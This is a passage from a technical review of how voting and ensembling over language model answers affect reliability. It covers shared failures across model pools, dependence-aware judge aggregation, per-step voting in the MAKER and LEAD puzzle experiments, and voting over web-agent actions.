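| Test | Models | Questions | All models wrong | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 67 | 330 | 5.2% | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 63 | 7.9% | 82.5% | 92.1% |
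| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0% | 84.6% | 100% |

These rates are based on few questions. All models failed together on 17 of the MATH problems and 5 of the programming problems, and the 95% interval for the programming rate is 2.6% to 17.6%.

The zero for GPQA is largely due to its multiple-choice format, because at least one of 52 models is almost certain to guess right. To remove this effect, Chen took away the options and had 18 models write out their answers to the same questions. Of the 79 questions with complete results, 12.7% had no correct answer from any model. A panel of five language models graded the answers, so shared errors among the graders may have affected this result. The rate was 24.1% when an answer counted as right only if all five graders accepted it, and 3.8% when one grader was enough. Even the lowest rate is above the zero from the multiple-choice test.

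A faulty answer key, or a grading program that cannot read a valid form of the answer, would also make every model fail. Chen guarded against this in the programming test by keeping only problems whose published solution passed his tests. The maths results are open to some doubt. The best of his 67 models scored 83.6%, while Qwen3-8B with reasoning scored 94.8% on MATH in Althoubi's experiment. The two scores are not directly comparable, because Chen used 330 of the problems and left out models built mainly for long reasoning. But a small model can match the ceiling of those 67 by reasoning for longer, which suggests that language models can solve many of the problems they all failed.

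The ceiling therefore applies only to a particular set of answers. New samples can lower the co-failure rate, as Brown and colleagues' extra samples raised coverage. A method that writes a new answer can also exceed the ceiling, as Yang, Li and colleagues' repair system did when it solved some programming tasks on which all three first attempts had failed.

Chen also tested whether pairwise correlations could approximately predict the co-failure rate. He used a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model in which each model has a hidden score on each question and is wrong when the score falls below its own threshold. Part of the score is specific to the model, and the rest is shared across models and can be read as the question's difficulty. With the shared part fitted to the measured correlations, the copula predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of the MATH problems,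 but the observed rate was 5.2%. Fitting every pair's correlation separately raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The prediction was accurate for two models and became worse as the pool grew. Chen concludes that all the models fail together on some questions in a way that pairwise correlations do not reveal. Faulty questions would produce the same pattern.

### Mixed models against repeated samples

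Choosing the right model for each question could improve accuracy, but it is hard to do in practice. On a mixture of easier benchmarks, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and a perfect choice among their answers would have scored 96.7%. Chen trained several routers to predict which model would be right. The simplest gained about half a percentage point over always using the best model, which could easily be chance, and two stronger ones did worse. When he asked GPT-5 mini to choose, it picked the best overall model for every question. The text of a question apparently gives little sign of which model will succeed where the best overall model fails.

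Majority voting did even worse. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from the 15 models and compared each trio's majority vote with that trio's best model. On average, the vote scored 10 points lower than the best model on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and 2 points lower on the easier mixture. Two weaker models often outvoted a stronger one, as in the example with accuracies of 90% and 70%.

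Combining different models helped when they were about equally good. Chen selected six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro and compared votes among them with votes among repeated samples from the single best model. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for different models and 0.80 for samples of one model. With three votes each, the mixed group scored 2.7 points higher on average. Chen repeated the analysis with 60 random divisions of the data, and the mixed group scored higher each time, by 1 to 5 points.

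Those 60 divisions all reuse the same questions and models, so they do not show that the advantage would hold elsewhere. On MATH, where the models' errors were more alike, the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance. Another way of combining the votes gave a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. Chen describes the benefit as supported in one setting rather than established.

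A mixed vote sometimes beats every member, as the vote among nine models did on GSM8K and Komiyama and colleagues' weighted mix did on the AIME, but those gains were small. For most users, a mixed vote is reasonable when several models are about equally good or when nobody knows which is best. If one model is clearly better on similar questions, the evidence favours using that model.

### Weighting and choosing voters by their errors

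A better counting rule might keep the benefits of a mixed panel without letting weaker or redundant voters decide the result. Kohli tried three such rules. Weighting each judge by its accuracy changed the panel's score by at most 0.2 points on any of the four tests, even though it used the answer key. The 1979 Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone, gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI and lost 1.3 on MNLI. The third rule, adapted from portfolio theory, gives less weight to judges that tend to err together. It closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

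In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) study how to choose which models to query. They prove that if errors are independent and the questions have two possible answers, the best group of k models is the k most accurate. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model can be a better choice because it adds information that the others lack. Their method starts with the model whose answers are most informative about the truth, then repeatedly adds the one that is most informative given the answers already collected.

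Turkmen and colleagues give the example of a true-or-false question about transport along nerve fibres. A group of four models from four companies, with an average accuracy of 72%, got it right, while a group of GPT models averaging 81% got it wrong because most of them made the same mistake. They report that, with the same number of calls, their method consistently beat simply choosing the most accurate models on medical exam questions, MMLU and film reviews.

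They use the Gaussian copula to describe how the models' errors depend on one another, and derive a limit from it. Suppose every model has accuracy α above one half, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores of any two models. However many models are added, the error of even the best possible rule does not fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. For models that are each right 80% of the time, the limit is an error rate of 3% if ρ is 0.2, 12% if it is 0.5, and 17% if it is 0.8. Reducing the correlation from 0.8 to 0.5 is therefore worth more than any number of extra models. The formula assumes that the copula is right, and in Chen's data the same kind of copula underestimated how often a large pool fails completely.

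Selecting models this way requires graded questions similar to those the system will face, because the method uses a record of when each model was wrong. Ten models can be right or wrong in 1,024 combinations, so estimating the probability of every combination directly would take many thousands of questions. A copula needs only ten accuracies and 45 pairwise correlations, but it misses patterns that involve three or more models. Turkmen and colleagues also mention a 2025 method by Ai and colleagues that weights votes using statistics on pairs of models. Pools X and Y show what pairwise statistics can miss. They have the same accuracies and correlations, yet the better rule for X would be to follow the minority whenever the models disagree.

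In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan go beyond weighting judges and model how their votes depend on each other. They use an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, where neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Judges that vote yes or no take the place of atoms, and a number for each pair of judges, called a coupling, describes how strongly the two tend to agree. The couplings can differ depending on whether the right answer is yes or no.

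That makes agreement evidence about the right answer. Suppose judges 2 and 3 each vote yes half the time whatever the truth is, so neither vote is useful alone. But their votes match 90% of the time when the right answer is no and 40% of the time when it is yes. If both vote yes and judge 1 votes no, the majority is for yes, but the match between judges 2 and 3 favours no by 90 to 40. Judge 1's vote is further evidence for no if judge 1 is better than a coin toss. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in such cases a rule that assumes independence can do no better than guessing, while the best rule approaches perfect accuracy as judges are added.

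They compared three rules on tasks in which about ten models from four companies judged the relevance of search results, the toxicity of text and the quality of summaries. The table shows the accuracy of each rule:

| Task | Assuming independence | Same couplings for both answers | Different couplings for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
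| Summaries | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

Allowing for dependence added 6 to 10 points. Nearly all of this gain came from the version with the same couplings for both answers, where the best rule is a weighted vote. The theoretical case in which agreement reveals the answer added at most about one point.

These gains are hard to reconcile with Kohli's results, where weighting barely helped. The effective number of votes does not measure how much information the votes contain, so Kohli goes too far in arguing that no weighting can extract a third independent opinion from about two effective votes. Differences between the tasks could explain the contrast. Weights help if some judges are much worse than others or lean heavily towards one answer, but Kohli's nine judges had similar error rates on MNLI. The gains in the table are relative to a rule that assumes independence, so they do not show that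 a panel would beat its best judge.

Balasubramanian and colleagues fit their model without an answer key. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the right answers from the current couplings and updating the couplings from those estimates. With ten judges and different couplings for each answer, there are 90 couplings and 20 individual tendencies to estimate. The paper reports that the gains grow with more judges and more data. Because the method uses only the votes, it cannot detect a mistake that all the judges share.

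Sasahara and colleagues describe a simpler warning sign that also needs no answer key. They calculate how often independent judges of a given accuracy would disagree, and treat a panel whose members disagree less often as possibly dependent. Easy questions also produce agreement, so a developer would have to account for them first.

### A fair test of mixing

A fair test would compare three systems that use equal numbers of calls: repeated samples from the best model, a mixed group of similarly accurate models, and the same mixed group with weights fitted to its errors. The experimenters should choose the best model and fit the weights on one set of questions, then score all three systems on another. Using separate questions would keep the selection from inflating the best model's score and would show whether the fitted weights work on new questions.

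The questions should be open-ended, so that lucky guesses cannot hide shared failures. The experimenters should check by hand every question that all the models miss, and draw several samples from each model to see which of these failures disappear on another attempt. If exactly one of the two votes, mixed or repeated, is correct on one question in ten, reliably detecting a 2.7-point difference in accuracy would take about 1,100 questions.

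If the mixed group wins on such a test, different models make usefully different mistakes, and the margin shows how much the extra models help. If it only ties with the repeated samples but its co-failure rate is low, the models do answer different questions correctly, and the remaining problem is to recognise which model is right on each question. If the co-failure rate is still several per cent after the faulty questions are removed, adding more of the same models will not help, and the missing answers have to come from longer reasoning, outside information or a person.

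## Whether splitting a task into small steps lets voting remove the errors

Voting should work best on questions that a model usually gets right, since it fails on those the model usually gets wrong. A developer can sometimes create such questions by splitting a long task into small steps and giving each step to a separate model call. Voting at every step then removes occasional errors before the next step builds on them. Von Neumann put majority gates between the stages of a circuit for the same reason. Li and colleagues found that voting on each step of a sum beat voting only on the final answer.

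Long tasks need this kind of correction because small error rates add up, as they did in von Neumann's one-bit memory. To have a 95% chance of completing a million steps without an error, a model could make only about one error per 20 million steps.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried to reach that level with a small, cheap model. Their system, MAKER, used voting to choose every move in a 1,048,575-move puzzle. This is the closest practical test so far of a threshold theorem for language models like the one for von Neumann's circuits.

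### A race to a lead of k votes

Like Adaptive-Consistency, MAKER stops sampling once one answer is far enough ahead, which for MAKER means k more votes than any other answer. It then passes that answer to the next step. With k = 3, sampling stops if the first three answers are identical. If the first four split 3 to 1, the leader is only two votes ahead and sampling continues.

The chance that the right answer wins follows from a symmetry. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. In the new sequence, the wrong answer wins. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every winning sequence, so it is also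 the ratio between the two answers' chances of winning:

chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At p = 0.7 and k = 3, a race is right 92.7% of the time and takes 6.4 votes on average. A fixed vote over seven samples is right 87.4% of the time. The race does better because it takes few votes on clear cases and more on close ones.

As in Condorcet's theorem, a larger k helps when the chance of a correct vote on a step is above one half and hurts when it is below. This threshold is lower when wrong votes are spread over several answers, so Meyerson and colleagues treat the case where all wrong votes go to the same answer as the worst case.

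A task of s steps succeeds only if the right answer wins every race, so its chance of success is the formula above raised to the power s. Setting this equal to a target t and solving for k gives

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up.

When s is large, t^(−1/s) − 1 is almost exactly −ln(t)/s, so k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. For 1,048,575 steps and a 95% chance of a perfect run, the top of the fraction is −16.83. At p = 0.9 the bottom is −2.20 and the result is 7.66, so k has to be 8. The table gives other cases for the same 95% target:

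| Chance that one vote is right | Lead needed, 1,048,575 steps | Average votes per step | Lead needed, a billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 42 | 210 | 59 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4.1 | 6 |
| 0.999 | 3 | 3.0 | 4 |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so making the task about a thousand times longer adds only a few votes, except when p, the chance that a single sample gets a step right, is close to one half. Using a more accurate model saves far more votes than shortening the task. The same logarithmic growth appears in the theory of noisy circuits that Tan, Ho and Chuang summarise.

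The formulas also show why the steps should be small. A call that carries out m steps gets them all right with probability p^m. Meyerson and colleagues compare the right answer with one wrong answer that has a single mistake and treat every other answer as wasted, so only a share p^(m − 1) of the calls counts towards the vote. At p = 0.99, that share is 91% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. Voting on 1,000 steps at a time would take about 23,000 calls for every vote that counts.

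### A million moves without a mistake

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier experiments that Meyerson and colleagues cite, reasoning models that had to produce the whole solution usually managed five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

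MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the current position, the last move and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model returns its move and the resulting position, and two answers count as the same vote only if both parts match exactly.

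The strategy determines the right answer at every step, so Meyerson and colleagues could measure error rates on a random sample of steps before paying for the whole run. Of the commercial models they tried, o3-mini, a reasoning model, made the fewest errors, and gpt-4.1-nano cost the least per token. But gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, had by far the lowest projected cost for the whole task. Its answers were short, and they were wrong on about one step in a thousand, an error rate at which a lead of three votes is enough. A much more expensive model would have cost more even if it never made a mistake, because it would still have to answer every step at least once.

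The full run, with k = 3, ended without an error. Most steps needed only three votes, and the number of undecided steps fell exponentially with each further vote. Accepting the first answer to collect three votes, whatever its lead, would also have given a perfect solution.

Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. The only legal move there was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13, but two wrong answers moved disk 13 to the peg that held disk 2. In both, the model had read that peg's list of disks from the wrong end and taken disk 14 for the top one. The two answers agreed on the move but put disk 13 at opposite ends of the list, so they counted as different answers and split the wrong votes. Winning required a lead of three votes, so with three answers the right one must have had 8, 9 or 10 of the 18. If the two wrong answers had counted as one, the vote would have been about level at that point.

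A model that errs once in a thousand tries would almost never give eight or more wrong votes on one step by chance. Something about this position made errors more likely, and Meyerson and colleagues say that a few other steps also had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason.

### Throwing away suspect answers

Before counting votes, MAKER reduces such errors by discarding any answer that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format and sampling a new one. In one long answer, the model treated disk 2 as movable although it was underneath disk 1. It found three legal moves when, according to the instructions, there should have been only one, and kept going over the problem until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens.

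Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, a hundred times the usual rate. Dropping them discards mostly correct answers, but a new sample costs very little when each call handles one move. Long answers were also so rare that dropping them hardly changed the average error rate.

Discarding suspect answers removed some of the cases where the first two votes on a step were both wrong. If errors fell evenly on all steps, this would happen on about one step in the entire run, since 1,048,575 × 0.001² is about 1. Meyerson and colleagues found that errors clustered, with many more such steps, when they allowed long answers and used a program that repaired badly formatted ones.

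The format check also verifies the content of answers to a small extent, since it rejects any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. A few more lines of code could have checked whether each move was legal, and would have rejected both wrong answers at step 10,241.

### What the perfect run leaves open

Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, and a short program can solve the puzzle without a language model. They reply that they wanted to test whether a model can carry out a very long list of instructions, separately from whether it can work out what to do. The run is good evidence that it can carry them out. They also note that models usually suggest the same strategy when nobody supplies one.

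The evidence that every step was above the threshold is weaker. Before the run, Meyerson and colleagues sampled two answers for each of 10,000 random steps and found no step where both were wrong. A step with a 50% error rate would produce two wrong answers only a quarter of the time, so this test could have missed more than a thousand such steps in the full puzzle. One perfect run also can't establish how often the system would succeed, because a system that failed half the time would still have an even chance of a perfect run.

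### Steps that the model usually gets wrong

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbe (2026) used the same voting rule on a puzzle where a few steps decide the result. In Checkers Jumping, a row has n red pieces on the left, n blue pieces on the right and one empty cell between them. A piece can slide forward into the empty cell or jump into it over one piece of the other colour. Swapping the two sides takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 143 for 11 pieces a side and 288 for 16.

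They too supplied the strategy and used a separate call for each move. The table shows how often two OpenAI models completed the puzzle when one call made each move, when calls voted until one move led by three votes, and when calls also looked several moves ahead. Most figures come from 50 runs.

| Model | Pieces a side | One call per move | Lead of three | Lookahead and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
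| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

Voting eliminated almost all failures at some sizes. With 16 pieces a side, it raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 4% to 96%. With 15 a side, which takes fewer moves, GPT-5.2 never finished, with or without voting. Neither the number of moves nor the average error rate can explain this difference.

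With one sample per move, o4-mini completed the 11-a-side puzzle 14% of the time. If its errors were spread evenly over the 143 moves, it would get 1.4% of them wrong, and voting on each move until one answer led by three votes would solve the puzzle in more than 99.9% of runs. The actual rate with voting was 76%. Both the 14% and the 76% would result if the model got six or seven moves right 74% of the time each and made no errors on the rest.

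On larger boards, Pushkin and Abbe found moves that o4-mini got wrong more than half the time. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, its error rate stayed below 8% at every step. For a step just below the threshold, at p = 0.45, the formula gives the right answer a 35% chance of winning the race with k = 3, 17% with k = 8 and 2% with k = 20. The equation for k gives a larger lead for longer tasks, but a larger lead makes this step more likely to fail. With k = 3, one such step limits the whole run to a 35% chance of success, even if every other step is perfect. The theorem therefore requires every step to be above the threshold, not just the average.

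Most errors on Checkers Jumping came from writing out the new board, not from choosing the move. At one hard step with 13 pieces a side, the samples from o4-mini all chose the right move but split 33 to 17 between two versions of the board. The wrong version was missing one red piece from a long row of them. GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue piece. In both cases the wrong samples agreed on the same board, whereas the wrong samples at MAKER's step 10,241 had split their votes. When Pushkin and Abbe took 32 votes per step, o4-mini did about as well at the full task as when it was given the move and only had to update the board.

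Towers of Hanoi avoids this difficulty because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbe suggest numbering the pieces or the cells in Checkers Jumping, but have not tested this.

A simple filter might work as well. No move changes the number of pieces, so a board of the wrong length must be wrong, and MAKER's format check already rejects the same mistake with disks. Pushkin and Abbe use MAKER's voting rule but do not report using such a filter. At the step with the 33 to 17 split, the filter would have left only right answers. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against voting alone than against MAKER's full method.

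Hard steps also differ between models. Pushkin and Abbe tested four models and found that errors from two different models overlapped less, move by move, than errors from two sets of runs of the same model. A mixed panel might therefore get past steps that its individual members get wrong, though they did not test one.

### Looking a few moves ahead

Pushkin and Abbe's own remedy, LEAD, changes the prompt when samples disagree. It first samples the next move eight times and accepts the answer if all eight agree. Otherwise, it prompts the model for the next eight moves in one answer, starting from the current position and also from the positions one, two and, for GPT-5.2, three moves earlier. Each of these longer answers counts as one vote for the result it implies for the current step. Sampling continues until one result leads by three votes.

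The earlier starting points matter because a confusing position may confuse the model only when it appears in the prompt. With 15 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started from the position just before that move. It was right 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and always right when it started two or three moves earlier. If the four starting points contribute equally, an average vote is right 81% of the time, and by the formula the right answer wins about 99% of the races. If all the votes started from the hard position, the right answer would win half of them.

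LEAD brought o4-mini from 0% to 80% with 13 pieces a side, but only to 52% with 12. Its first stage may be a weak point because it accepts any unanimous answer. If a model gets a step wrong 90% of the time, then in 43% of cases all eight answers will be wrong and the method will not look ahead. LEAD also uses at least eight calls per step instead of the plain vote's three. A plain vote with a larger lead might do as well on steps above the threshold, but only a different prompt, a different model or a check can help on steps below it.

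### Theorems for chains of calls

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove a more general result for tasks with several possible wrong answers at each step. Suppose a task is a chain of n calls, each starting from the previous result. At every correct state, the right next state is more likely than any wrong one by at least γ, and there are at most A wrong ones. A plurality vote at each step then keeps the chance of any mistake in the chain below δ if the number of votes per step is proportional to

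ln(An/δ) / γ².

The logarithm arises for the same reason as in MAKER. The chance that voting picks the wrong answer at a given step falls exponentially as votes are added. Any of the n steps can fail, so each step needs only enough extra votes to cut its error rate by a factor of n, and that number grows as log n.

They also prove that, in some tasks, no method can do much better if it samples only at the current step and never learns whether it was right. When the right answer has a 60% chance and the only wrong one has 40%, γ is 0.2. With those odds, a chain as long as the 20-disk puzzle's and a 5% chance of failure, their bound is about 92 calls per step on average, while MAKER's race would take 210.

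In the tasks used for this proof, later steps look the same whether or not an earlier step was wrong. In many real tasks, an error can show up later, as when a wrong entry in a set of accounts stops the totals from matching. The proof doesn't cover methods that look for such contradictions, or that sample again from earlier steps as LEAD does.

Checking changes the compute needed much more than clever voting does. With a perfect check after every step, the system retries until the check accepts an answer. Each step then takes the equivalent of (1 + c)/(1 − ε) calls on average, where ε is the error rate and c is the compute for a check relative to a call. At ε = 0.4 and c = 1, this is 3.3 calls per step regardless of task length, compared with 210 for the race.

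Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, prove a threshold theorem for a network of agents and checks. They use the mathematics of error-correcting codes, which recover a message when some of its bits are missing. A task consists of many claims that are each true or false, and each check covers a few of them. In one example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even has an error in the third of its four steps. If a check covering the first three steps finds an error and the first two are known to be right, the third must be wrong, even if the agent assigned to judge it gave no answer. Their theory predicts what share of the claims stays unresolved as the network grows, and how much missing output from agents, checks and messages the network can tolerate.

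Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik's theory assumes that agents and checks may fail to answer but never confidently give a wrong answer, and it leaves out correlated failures. It therefore suits systems built around proof checkers or test programs. It does not cover the lost checkers in Pushkin and Abbe's puzzle, an error that repeated model runs presented as a finished answer.

### From puzzles to arithmetic and maths problems

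Meyerson and colleagues also tested a version of MAKER that had to find its own steps, using gpt-4.1-mini for all the agents, on multiplication of five-digit and six-digit numbers. One agent proposed several ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and other agents voted on them. The agents split the parts in the same way, down to a fixed depth, and voted again when solving and combining them. Accuracy rose with the number of votes, reaching 100% for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit numbers. This is a more demanding test than the million-move run because nobody supplied the steps, but multiplication is a standard procedure that the model has probably seen many times.

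Zhao, Guo and colleagues tested per-step voting on a frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each task was a chain of 16 steps, and at each step the model multiplied a number by one constant, added another and kept the last 16 digits. Without voting, Astra made an error on about 4.9% of the steps and got 51 of 100 chains right. With 15 votes per step, it was tested on six chains and got them all right, and the vote picked the right answer at all 96 steps.

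Six successes in a row would happen about 2% of the time at the unaided success rate of 51%, so the vote almost certainly helped. But 96 votes are too few to reveal much about rare hard steps. If one step in a hundred were below the threshold, a sample of 96 would include no such step 38% of the time. Astra's error rate varied sharply from one state to another, as in the puzzles.

Voting also used many more calls, at 240 per chain. A system that checked the result after every four steps, and redid them if the check failed, used the equivalent of 25 calls per chain and failed on 1 chain in 100. This comparison is biased toward checking, because the check was a program that combined the constants of the four steps and calculated the right result itself, and a task with such a program doesn't need the model.

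Their test on ordinary maths problems is closer to real use, although it used checking instead of voting. They gave Astra 70 chains of 16 problems from MATH, in which each problem needed the previous answer. When one call handled a whole chain, every answer was right in 64 of the 70. Splitting the chain into separate calls that each received the full history raised this to 65. When each call received only what it needed and a second call accepted or rejected the answer, every answer was right in all 70 chains. Splitting alone did almost nothing here, so the improvement came from the shorter prompts, the check or both.

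### Measuring every step

Voting at every step can make long practical tasks reliable only if few enough of their steps fall below the threshold. Sampling a few steps can't show whether that's true. Even if 1,000 randomly chosen steps are all above the threshold, up to three in every thousand could still fall below it, which would be enough to make a million-step task fail.

A task of about 1,000 steps would be long enough to need correction and short enough to measure completely. It could be converting accounts from one format to another, or translating a program one function at a time. The experimenters would need to be able to grade every step without showing the grades to the system. Sampling each step 50 times would give its error rate and show whether its wrong answers agree. The experimenters could then use the formula to predict the success rate of the whole task and compare it with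 the actual rate.

Running the task 100 times with a lead of three and 100 times with a lead of eight would test whether every step is above the threshold. This would take about 1.1 million calls, a third of what the Hanoi puzzle took. Success should rise with the larger lead if every step is above the threshold, but fall from about 35% to 17% if one step has p = 0.45 and the others almost never fail.

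Two further runs could show whether hard steps are fixed features of the model. One would reword the prompt for each vote, which Meyerson and colleagues suggest as a way to make errors less alike. The other would discard answers that break simple rules of the task. If the hard steps disappear, better prompts and filters can make the theorem apply to a task. If they remain, adding votes will only make the wrong answers more likely to win, and those steps need a different model, a finer split or a real check. The experimenters should also let the model divide the task itself, since outside puzzles nobody may know what the small steps are.

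## Whether voting works for agents that act and report to other agents

In the puzzles and arithmetic chains, each step had one right result, and a program could tell whether two answers matched. Agents that browse the web or work in teams produce fewer answers that can be compared and counted. Two different clicks can lead to the same page, and a report to another agent leaves out much of what its writer saw. Often no two agents in a team have worked on the same question.

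### Voting on what to click

Lee, Erdogan and colleagues tested the simplest form of voting over actions in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026). Their agent ran on the open model gpt-oss-120b. At each step, it received a cleaned-up copy of the page's code and chose one of eight actions, such as clicking, typing, scrolling or stopping with an answer. They sampled up to 20 candidate actions per step, carried out the most common one, and repeated the process on the resulting page.

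They used two main sets of tasks. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks of about 8 to 12 steps, and a program checks whether the agent succeeded. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on real websites, which took 17 steps on average, and another model judges success. The table shows the share of tasks completed:

| Candidates per step | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
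| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

On WebArena-Lite, five candidates added 3.6 points, and the next fifteen added only 0.6 while quadrupling the number of tokens. On Online-Mind2Web, every increase in the number of candidates lowered success, and 20 candidates used 21 times as many tokens as one. Lee and colleagues ran that test only once, but the fall from about 68 completed tasks to about 45 is larger than chance would usually produce.

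If the agent had a 91% chance of getting each step right on WebArena-Lite, it would complete a ten-step task 39% of the time, which matches its result with one candidate. A vote over five would then get more than 99% of steps right and complete about 94% of tasks, but the agent completed 42.4%. This calculation is crude, because some wrong clicks do no harm and some tasks are longer than others. Still, the gap is so large that the agent's errors must cluster on steps where it usually goes wrong, as they did in Checkers Jumping.

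### When the right action splits its votes

Taking more votes can also lower accuracy even when the agent usually picks the right action. Suppose the right action is to search a shop for a product, and 60% of the samples do this, split evenly among three wordings of the search. The other 40% all click the same wrong menu. One sample is right 60% of the time, a vote over five 49% of the time, and a vote over twenty only 25%. Accuracy falls because the right answers are split among different wordings while the wrong ones all match, as can also happen with programs.

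Lee and colleagues think this vote splitting probably caused the fall on Online-Mind2Web, although their system already tried to prevent it. Before each count, an extra model call merged actions of the same type on the same part of the page if their text meant the same, such as stopping with "N/A" or with "Not found". The model was supposed to keep actions separate when unsure, and could not merge a search with a menu click even if both led to the same page. Some splitting may have remained, but they did not measure how much. The fall would also occur if the agent's most common action was wrong at a few crucial steps.

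A test on 341 easier web tasks gives only weak support for grouping. Without grouping, success fell from 83.3% with one candidate to 81.8% with sixteen and 80.1% with thirty-two. Grouping gained about four tasks at eight candidates, where success was 84.5%, and about one at sixteen, where it was 82.1%. Lee and colleagues say grouping restored the expected benefit of more samples, but success with grouping still fell between eight and sixteen candidates, and they give no grouped result for thirty-two.

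### Grouping answers by meaning

Letting a model judge which answers agree is an older idea than web agents. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) proposed it for open-ended text. The method puts all the sampled answers into one prompt and asks the model to select the most consistent one. If the answer is a list of names, for example, the model can pick the response whose names appear most often in the others, even if no two lists are identical.

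The model that compares the answers can make mistakes, like von Neumann's faulty vote counter. Oh and Lee (2025) report in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* that the method is less accurate than an ordinary count on benchmarks with short answers. Their alternative, which compares learned numerical summaries of the responses, did better on average on both short and long answers and added at most 0.9% to the running time.

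A model may also skip the comparison. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) shows two examples of the universal method. Given several solutions to a school maths problem, the model went through them step by step. Given several programs for one task, it picked one without comparing them. Two examples are weak evidence, but a plain count works worst on answers such as programs, so grouping by meaning would be most useful there.

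### Asking for a judgement only when the vote is close

Lee and colleagues also tried replacing the vote count with an arbiter, an extra call that reads the page and the candidate actions and picks one. It helped a lot on Online-Mind2Web, but it sometimes overruled a correct consensus. In one task, the agent had to find meat substitutes in an online grocery shop. Nine of ten candidates chose to scroll down, which was right because the category was further down the page. The arbiter chose to click on "Pantry Staples" instead, and the task failed.

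The success rate was 35.0% on tasks in which the arbiter overruled at least one vote with a lead of more than 70 percentage points, and 46.9% on the other tasks. Task length may explain part of this difference, since a long and difficult task gives the arbiter more chances to overrule a vote.

Their adaptive method, CATTS, therefore uses the arbiter only when the vote is unclear. It samples candidates and measures either the gap between the two leading actions or how widely the votes spread. If the votes largely agree, it carries out the most common action, and otherwise it calls the arbiter. The arbiter ran on roughly half of the steps. The table shows success with five candidates per step, next to a single sample:

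| Method | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| Vote over five | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| Arbiter at every step | 42.8% | 27.4% |
| CATTS, best setting | 47.9% | 32.0% |

The scores in the last row are somewhat inflated, because Lee and colleagues chose the best cut-off for an unclear vote on the same tasks they report. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried on WebArena-Lite, CATTS scored 45.6%. CATTS also beat the vote by 6.1 points when run with Qwen3.5-122B and by 1.8 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In the settings shown in the table, it used 12% fewer tokens than a five-candidate vote on WebArena-Lite and 4% more on Online-Mind2Web. On both, it used more than four times as many tokens as a single candidate.

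These results differ from Bahuguna's on science questions, where a gate that chose between a small vote and a large one gained nothing. When the votes disagree, CATTS uses a different kind of judgement, made by a model that sees all the candidates. It still accepts a lopsided vote, so it doesn't correct steps where most candidates make the same mistake.

### Passing votes up a hierarchy

In large agent systems, workers often report to branch leads, who report to a top agent. A vote can pass through such a hierarchy without loss only if the leads pass on the right information. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, worked this out by calculating exact probabilities for nine workers who each vote yes or no, with three workers under each of three leads. They did not run any language models.

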